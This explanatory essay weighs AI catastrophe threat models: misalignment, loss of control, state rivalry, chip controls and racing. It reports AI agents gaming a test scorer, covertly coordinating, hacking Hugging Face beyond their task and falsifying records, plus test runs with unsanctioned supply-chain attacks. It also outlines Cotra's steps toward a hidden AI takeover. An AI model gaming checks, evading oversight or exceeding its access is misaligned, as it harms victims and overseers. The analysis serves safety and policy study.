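Even a system that seeks power may not get it. It would need computers, money and probably human labour, and it would face defenders with AI tools of their own. Being better than humans at some tasks does not make a system able to do everything. Carlsmith accepts all this but replies that no single system has to win, because people could lose power to many competing systems, much as chimpanzees lost power to humans without any one human ruling the world.

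Others reject the concept of misalignment itself. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have long criticised environmental predictions of catastrophe, and who claim no expertise in AI, call it incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores the limits of its task. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but it has less force if the first case is called misuse, since that model is doing what its user intends. A harder problem is that, as Carlsmith concedes, he has no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's goals or from some other fault. He says one could, if necessary, drop the word "alignment" and talk only about unintended behaviour.

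He also doubts his own position on more general grounds, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most people he discusses the subject with already share his concern.

### A powder keg that needs no villain

In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Their argument does not require the system to have a wrong goal.

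An AI system could act against the wishes of the people running it because of misalignment or because of a "pure malfunction", an ordinary failure in a system whose goals are fine. For example, some older GPT models, when asked about one rare string of letters, explained the unrelated word "distribute". This is a curiosity in a chatbot, but a similar failure in a system that runs a power grid or chooses military targets could kill people, even though no person intended harm and the system had no harmful goal.

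People may create the state of vulnerability by giving a system wide access because it is useful or because competitors are doing the same. A capable system may also create it by exploiting weaknesses to gain access nobody meant it to have. In the hospital case, both happened on a small scale, since the firm gave its agent an unrestricted connection and the agent found the password.

Stix and colleagues sort the outcomes into three degrees:

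| Degree | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, and below the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction |

Their boldest claim is that once a society is in the state of vulnerability, most paths eventually lead to one of the two worse outcomes. Nobody can guarantee that both triggers will always be avoided, so every deployment carries some risk.

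This argument is limited because counting possible paths doesn't show how likely each one is, and Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 1% a year. If it stays at 1%, the chance of at least one disaster within a century is 63%. But if people learn from small failures and halve the yearly chance every year, the chance of ever having a disaster stays below 2%. The claim that a disaster will eventually happen therefore holds only if the yearly chance stops falling at some point. Stix and colleagues do give a reason to think it might: the risk changes whenever a system gets new abilities, tools or permissions, so each change resets the yearly chance.

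The two triggers also seem to lead to different outcomes. Malfunctions look more likely to cause bounded losses, because a broken system doesn't hide from the people repairing it. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The exception is a system that controls something whose effects can't be reversed, such as nuclear weapons. Stix and colleagues would refuse to let AI control these directly, whatever the benefits.

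### Hugging Face, July 2026

Until 2026, most of the public evidence for the second premise came from small cases, such as an agent that edited the tests it was meant to pass. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their underlying abilities. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because exploiting the given weakness could not produce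 the flag.

The fullest outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

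Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. (Words such as "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, the working notes a model produces.) As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day.

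The agents instead organised large projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the group would learn from the result. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects, and about 700 agents joined it. METR's investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

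Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one that recognised this but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete Hugging Face's systems, but kept using its illicit access. At least one refused to take part at all after judging the activity malicious, according to an excerpt from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. A handful considered telling OpenAI, but none did.

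OpenAI had some warning before the attack. Shivam reports that agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since May and had reached the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had used, but within days the agents found another way to communicate through it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

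The record has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and covered only the week of the attack, leaving out the incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries about what an agent had done, though all the examples they saw were small. AI did much of the analysis because there was far too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. One reader on LessWrong thought the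 terms far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

### Anthropic's breaches and the British tests

Days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic said three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, the earliest of which dated back to April. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

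The misconfiguration matters for classifying these breaches. A breach was a mistake, in Shah and colleagues' sense, if the models took a real organisation for a practice target, and misalignment if they recognised that the target was real and went ahead. As with the hospital agent, the two cases would look the same from outside.

In one set of 122 test runs, the UK's AISI recorded 19 actions that nobody had sanctioned. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one in 12. The agents had internet access, and the safety classifiers were off. The count doesn't separate trivial oversteps from serious ones, so it is better evidence that agents act outside their tasks than of how much harm they would do.

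In September, The Next Web reported on AISI's test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The test was entirely simulated. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs.

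Astra, the newer model, completed such attacks between four and five times as often as Sol, the older one. Completing an attack depends on both propensity and capability, so Astra may not be more inclined to overstep. Sol may have tried as often and failed more. Separating propensity from capability would require knowing how many attacks each model attempted. For the companies that such an attack might hit, the number of completed attacks is what matters.

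All four sets of results come from models that were missing some of their normal safeguards. An essay in Breakthrough Journal emphasizes this, arguing that every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is useful but explains only part of what happened. Turning off a filter on hacking explains why the agents *could* attack Hugging Face, but not why they chose a target unrelated to their task. The essay's better explanation is that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave agents with this habit impossible tasks and enormous amounts of computing power. But a habit of cheating that developers did not intend to teach is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment.

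### Wrong goals or missing locks

In September 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the two communities who know most about such incidents have drawn opposite lessons from them.

AI safety researchers mostly see the incidents as an alignment crisis. They think the agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them, and that future agents will do the same more skillfully and while revealing less of their reasoning. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

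Security practitioners mostly attribute the attack to negligence by OpenAI. The company gave agents trained in hacking a shared service through which they could reach one another and the outside world, and it failed to notice for days. One reader commented under Cotra's essay on the attack that OpenAI could have unplugged the internet.

Alignment researchers focus on the second premise, the unintended aim, while security practitioners focus on the third and fourth, access and oversight. Harm of this kind requires all three, so both groups can be right about what caused the attack. But they disagree about which of these premises people will still be able to make false when agents are much more capable.

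Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from control, which limits what the model can do from outside it. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI neglected known control methods that would have prevented the attack. But they don't think decades-old security practice is enough for AI agents, and they expect control to keep up only if companies invest much more in it. They argue that an extra dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also reject the assumption that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and defend against each.

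They admit to some mistakes as well. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, as opposed to releasing them. The first admission weakens the argument from missing locks as a source of comfort. If one of the leading companies, with a warning two months earlier, left the door open, then "known methods would have stopped it" is a statement about what companies could do. The fourth premise depends on what they actually do. (OpenAI has since tightened its security and monitoring.)

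The events also give the other side some support. After OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within days. A fully isolated machine might have contained them, but a company that wants agents to install software, use tools and work with other systems cannot isolate all of them all the time.

### How far this was from a permanent loss

Set against the five premises, the attack on Hugging Face looks like this:

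| Premise | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Serious harm | Partly: the agents broke into a real company, but the harm was small next to a catastrophe |
| Unintended aim | Yes: to fool the scorer of a test |
| Access | Yes, though OpenAI had not meant to give it |
| Failed oversight | Yes, for days |
| Harm nobody can undo | No: the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI contained the problem |

This was probably a deviation in Stix and colleagues' terms. The agents also had a narrow aim, which was to get a passing score. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to survive the test or keep access to Hugging Face's systems afterwards. They did seek power in Carlsmith's sense, since they gained access and recruited help for an unintended goal, but only as much as that goal required.

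Cotra, one of METR's investigators, nevertheless finds the attack alarmingly close to a full AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way" there. By cheating, she means cases in which a single agent altered a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped, and some falsified their records.

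Cotra describes several more steps from there to a takeover. First, agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. They would compromise the systems meant to detect it, and then draw in newer and more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden group would come to control the company and the development of its next models. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models, which would let the group seize physical power. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months. Some readers first thought she was predicting a takeover in that time, which is a much stronger claim.

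Cotra makes clear that "more than 50% of the way" is her feeling about the distance covered. The later steps have no precedent, and each gives people a chance to intervene. Another reader questioned whether "rogue" is the right word for agents that were trying very hard to complete their task. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, but it matters for the forecast because agents whose only goal is a test score have no reason to hide inside a company for months. Cotra's path therefore requires agents with more persistent goals as well as greater skill.

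Narayanan and Kapoor read the same facts more hopefully. The agents' behaviour came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, yet the public still reacted fiercely. One would expect this if dangers grow gradually and society has time to respond. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and were hardly trying to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had been concerned with human investigators. If she is right, their clumsiness is poor evidence of what they can conceal. Giving agents a reason to hide from human reviewers, then measuring how often the reviewers caught them, would help settle this.

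The International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, judged current systems to be well short of causing a loss of control. According to The Korea Times's summary, some of the necessary abilities are beginning to appear but are still too weak. The report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". It was published in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development and warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

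## Rival states, armed forces and the pace of development

People who propose slowing AI development are often told that China would not slow down too. This objection concerns a government with laboratories, an army and a budget, which nobody can stop by closing an account or calling the police.

States can be involved in an AI catastrophe in three ways, which public debate often conflates. In the *dominance* model, a rival state gains a decisive advantage from AI and dictates terms to everyone else. In the *weapons-programme* model, a state uses AI to build weapons it could not otherwise build, or to build them sooner. In the *escalation* model, a military AI system makes a mistake, or acts faster than people can follow, and starts a conflict that neither government chose.

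### A lead, an arsenal and an accident

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the dominance model in the most detail and distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power and water systems at once, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed the rival's ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because some missiles, on submarines or mobile launchers, would survive a first strike. An AI system that could track every submarine or find every launcher would end that protection, as would a working missile shield.

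The lead would come from AI systems that do AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. A rival six months behind would then trail by what used to be five years of progress.

A state can run a dangerous weapons programme without leading in AI. It might use a second-rate model to improve a pathogen or a missile. Unlike the terrorist cell in the chain of five steps, such a state already has scientists, materials and buildings. It is closer to the expert team with one weak point, for which help at a single step can matter a great deal. Limits on access do little to stop it, since a state can run an open-weight model or train its own. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* uses bioweapons to argue that misuse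 is a very different problem depending on who does it.

A conflict can escalate even when no one wants a war. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait, and each has an AI system that defends its networks. One system mistakes a burst of maintenance traffic for an attack and cuts the other navy's radar link. The other system treats the loss of radar as the start of an assault and shuts down the power at a port. By the time the admirals speak to each other, each side has suffered a real attack that its admiral must explain to a minister.

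A human supervisor helps only if there is time to act. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence, proposes measuring the total time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do, deliver the order and confirm that it worked. If these stages took 60, 120, 20 and 40 seconds, the full response would take four minutes. If the system's next irreversible step came after 90 seconds, the officer in charge could not influence it, whatever the rules on human command. The remedy in that case is to set limits in advance that the system cannot rewrite.

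The same piece describes a military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the withdrawal, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps redirecting shipments through another service. By the piece's test, control has failed at that point, with no need to prove that the system meant to disobey.

This case has most of the elements of the AI-actor threat model. The navies' systems can do serious harm, they act on an error, oversight is too slow, and a war can't be undone. The main difference is how the system gets its access. OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their test, whereas an armed force deliberately gives its system control of weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to hand over more and more control through small decisions that each look sensible, because a force without AI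 would lose to one that had it.

A civilian system could also start such a crisis. In September 2026, while China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Alpert, in *US v China*, thinks this raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts by AI with no political decision behind them, though Brundage and colleagues had mentioned it in 2018. The intrusion would have been much harder to explain as an accident if the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry instead of an American ally.

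### Misuse by the weak and misuse by the strong

"Misuse" also covers both weak groups gaining dangerous abilities and powerful people extending the power they already have. A cult that wants nerve gas becomes dangerous only if someone or something supplies the ability it lacks. A president who intends to stay in office after losing an election could use AI to watch far more opponents than his police can, and to do without some of the officials who might refuse to help.

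Most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop outsiders, such as a cult. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, remove hazardous material from the training data and check who their customers are. These measures all limit access, so they fail against someone who is authorised to use the system. A chief executive does not need to trick a model that the company owns, and a government that takes over the company also gets the model. Stronger computer security keeps out thieves but does not stop authorised users from misusing the model.

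Refusals have some value against insiders. If the standard model will not help plan a coup, an executive who wants that help needs a version without safeguards, and the company can require several employees to approve its use. A plot then needs more people, any of whom may reveal it. This works less well against abuses that look like office work, such as sorting a million messages by political opinion, and it does nothing if the whole government is involved. Disclosure helps more, because a handful of people will find it harder to gain great power unnoticed if outsiders know what models a company has and who uses them.

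*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), an essay on ways that AI might go badly wrong, lists the concentration of power among a few people separately from catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The separation is useful because the remedies can conflict. Keeping the strongest models away from terrorists means limiting access to a few people, which makes matters worse if they are the wrong people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on advanced AI could use it for surveillance that makes a totalitarian regime unshakable.

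The dominance model is about powerful countries misusing AI. An American company's terms of service will not restrain the Chinese army, so the proposals aimed at rival states target chips, which the company does not control once they have left the factory.

### Chips that ask for permission

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says such controls are hard to target well because neither exporters nor officials have reliable information. Narrow rules let chips reach forbidden buyers, while broad ones make American firms lose customers.

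An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposed putting the rules on the chip itself. It opens with a threat model in which "irresponsible actors" use AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons, all of which are threats from human actors. The immediate purpose of the proposal is to enforce export controls against people who smuggle or divert chips.

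The design centres on a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module checks that the chip's basic software is genuine and up to date. It can also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews at intervals. If the authorities find that somebody has smuggled a batch of chips, they stop renewing the keys and the chips stop working. A second function lets the owner prove a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing the data. A sealed area of the chip certifies the answer.

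A chip could also report where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and several landmarks at known locations. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signal within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The method locates the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country it is in.

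These controls fail if someone with physical access to the chip can bypass the module. CNAS therefore considers three settings, in which the owner is minimally, covertly or openly hostile to the controls. If inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave a permanent mark; otherwise, the chip has to withstand the attack. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build strong enough protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tougher design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip, each checking for authorisation, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling just one.

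Someone worried about loss of control would want to regulate much the same hardware for a different purpose. Imagine 100,000 advanced chips in Texas and another 100,000 in Guizhou, in southern China. An American export control applies to the chips in Guizhou but not to those in Texas. But a company in either place can lose control of an AI system, so a limit on training that addresses this danger has to bind both.

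| Function | To keep AI from a rival or a terrorist | To prevent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden buyer | Shows whether every party has declared its data centres |
| Operating licence | Lapses for smuggled chips | Lapses for everyone during an agreed pause |
| Record of computation | Reveals a forbidden customer's large training runs | Shows that no party, one's own side included, has exceeded the limit |
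| Cap on linked chips | Stops a buyer from combining small lots into a supercomputer | Keeps all parties below an agreed scale |
| Who holds the key | The exporting government or the manufacturer | Several parties, who must agree |

The last row is the hardest to change. An exporter that can switch off another country's computers will want to keep that power, and no other country will accept it as a neutral referee. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions one way around this, a chip that runs only if several parties give cryptographic consent. One reason the paper gives for an off-switch is that a normal way of developing AI might turn out to produce power-seeking systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also covers both uses, with location checks for export controls and possible caps on how many chips anyone may connect. CNAS itself lists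 enforcing future international agreements on training as a later application.

Building the hardware for export control first may make it less useful for verifying a treaty. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers if they associate American chips with American surveillance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. CNAS says its own design needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door. Even so, a government that suspects Washington of using a chip to spy is unlikely to trust that chip to verify that Washington is complying with the treaty.

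### Threatening to break the other side's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In this standoff, a state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project rather than wait for a treaty.

The argument for MAIM starts from a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, other states are at its mercy. The threatened state therefore has a motive to stop the project even if it doesn't know which would happen. This makes MAIM unusual among proposals on AI, because the threat to stop the project addresses both the dominance model and the AI-actor model.

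The sabotage could go up a ladder of increasingly open steps:

1. Spies read the messages of a rival's AI developers.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage a training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defence would be difficult, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still have employees whom a rival could bribe. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on what each rung means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre running a harmless chatbot service. They have little faith in a voluntary halt to development, because armed forces want the abilities that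 would trigger it and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Terrorists are harder to deter than great powers, so for them the paper proposes chip controls, secured model weights and safeguards on models. In the formula Threat = Intent × Capability, these measures limit the capability of everyone except the great powers, while deterrence reduces the great powers' intent.

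*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it slows both sides. But the paper also argues that deterrence is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently and carries a serious risk of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and a state would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and starting a war.

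A stray AI agent could also upset the standoff, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face looks to its target like escalation by a rival state. Hackers who covertly corrupt a model's training to make it perform poorly might instead make it unreliable in ways that its developers miss, and so cause the loss of control that the sabotage was supposed to prevent.

### When racing pays

A country that is choosing between racing and slowing down has two dangers to compare. Racing lowers the chance that a rival leads. It also leaves less time for testing and repair, which raises the chance of losing control. So racing is the better choice only if

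fall in the chance that a rival leads × harm of that > rise in the chance of losing control × harm of that

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose racing cuts the chance of a rival lead from 50% to 30%, and that a rival lead has a harm of 10 and a permanent loss of control a harm of 100. Racing then reduces the expected harm from a rival lead by 0.20 × 10 = 2. If it also raises the chance of losing control by two percentage points, it adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 in expected harm, which cancels the benefit.

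| Fall in the chance of a rival lead | Harm of a rival lead | Harm of losing control | Rise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 100 | 2 points |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 points |
| 0.20 | 50 | 100 | 10 points |
| 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 20 points |

The bottom row is for people who think that domination by a rival would be as bad as anything an uncontrolled AI could do. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If a rival's lead has a harm of 10 and loss of control a harm of 100, a ten-point rise in the risk of losing control adds 10 to the expected harm. Racing could at most offset that, and only by turning a certain rival lead into an impossible one.

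Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that.

The simple comparison leaves out the rival's own risk of losing control, which would harm everyone. This is the best argument for racing. Keep the invented harms, and suppose that a country in a hurry has a 6% chance of losing control if it leads, while a careful one has a 2% chance. The country leads in 70% of cases if it races and in 50% if it slows down. The overall chance of losing control then depends on what the rival does:

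| The rival's risk if it leads | Overall risk if the country races | Overall risk if it slows down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% whatever the country does | 6.0% | 4.0% | Neither |
| 10% whatever the country does | 7.2% | 6.0% | Racing |
| 6% in a race, but 2% if the country slows down | 6.0% | 2.0% | Slowing down |

If the rival is reckless and will stay that way, slowing down gives the more dangerous developer more influence over the future. If the rival's risk is above 16%, racing would even lower the total chance of losing control. But if the rival is hurrying only because it is in a race, slowing down makes both sides safer. Much of the argument over pace is therefore about China, and about whether anyone could verify that it had slowed down.

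### "The risk of not being first is high"

On 4 October 2026, President Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, his national intelligence chief, as head of a new White House task force meant to keep the United States in the lead on AI. Clayton had told the Wall Street Journal the day before that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He said that not being first increases the risks, particularly those from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them.

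The first half of this concerns only the left-hand side of the comparison. It may well be true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the risk on that side also has to outweigh the harm on the other. The second half is relevant to loss of control if "unidentified risks" include it. A country with a comfortable lead can stop to test its systems without falling behind, but the lead brings this benefit only if the country does stop. Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. A government that thinks every pause helps its rival will never use its lead to stop and test.

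Trump has also argued that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI. This addresses the threat from people but not the threat from AI systems acting on their own, where there is no one to arrest.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities count as "leading in AI", how large the lead must be, and how a slightly better model would defeat an army. Factories, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also decide wars, and if they still matter, being second in AI is less of a disaster than Clayton suggests. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh them all, a rival's lead would be terrible, but loss of control would also be more likely, and Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

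Clayton could reply that nobody knows how large a lead must be to matter, and that a country that waits to find out may not get a second chance. This is a fair reason to stay close to the lead, but it gives less support for treating speed as the only thing that counts.

### The case for slowing down while ahead

Amodei (2026) took nearly the opposite position three weeks earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still sees AI in the hands of authoritarian powers as a danger. But he writes that AI has been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He gives two reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what more capable misaligned agents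 might do. He warns that such agents could soon create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He does not want a halt. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its employees, to check that it does what it claims.
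- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he acknowledges how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

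Amodei adds the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, guard models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wants to reduce the chance of losing control of AI while using chip controls to keep a rival from becoming more likely to take the lead. How long a slowdown can last without giving up the lead depends on the lead's size. If Chinese open-weight models are six months to a year behind, as Rescorla estimates, a two-year slowdown would use up the whole lead unless the controls also slow China.

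The controls may also hinder the last step. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing has obvious reasons to say so, but from its position, a slowdown in which the United States keeps its lead and China loses its chips does look like the dominance model with the roles reversed. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

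The domestic objection concerned who was making the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and that regulation can change its course, but he rejects letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company currently in the lead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. Its interest does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it might influence the kind of limit he favours, since an equal slowdown for all companies would keep the leader ahead. Embedded evaluators would help reveal whether companies keep their promises, but somebody else would still have to decide what those promises should be.

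Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps. In it, Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the chance depends on how developers train, inspect and, if necessary, hold back their models. His objection is a useful correction to the invented figures of 6% and 2%, which treat speed as the only cause of risk. A company could lower its risk at the same speed by spending more on control. Amodei and the advocates of racing disagree about whether it could lower the risk enough without also slowing down.

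### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi's September visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They published slightly different texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference seems to be one of vocabulary, although most other writing uses "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond present systems.

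Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This concern fits the escalation model, and a direct line is a good way to address it. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington could tell Beijing within the hour, and Beijing could at least compare the explanation with its own logs. The line would be less useful if the company responsible for the agent had not yet noticed the break-in, just as OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for days.

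After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Rediff also quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which described Xi as speaking more generally of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". Such an agreement would address escalation directly, but "involved" could mean anything from a considered decision to an officer having 90 seconds to press a button. An older US-led declaration, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023, goes further on paper by committing governments to be able to disengage or deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended ways.

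Neither the September texts nor the reported results from Shenzhen limit the training of AI systems in either country. The dispute over chips has intensified. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its export restrictions days before the summit and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

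## Cases in which people and AI systems are both actors

If an AI agent broke into a ministry in Beijing, the first question on the new line to Washington would be whether anybody had ordered it. That may be hard to answer, because people and AI systems can divide the work of an attack in many ways. Three narrower questions help:

1. Who set the aim?
2. Who chose the harmful step?
3. Who could have stopped it?

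The aim is the result the actions work toward. The harmful step is the first action the victim would have objected to, such as logging in with a guessed password. "Chose" means only that a person or system picked this action over others. Someone could have stopped the harmful step if they had the power to intervene and a way to learn of the danger in time.

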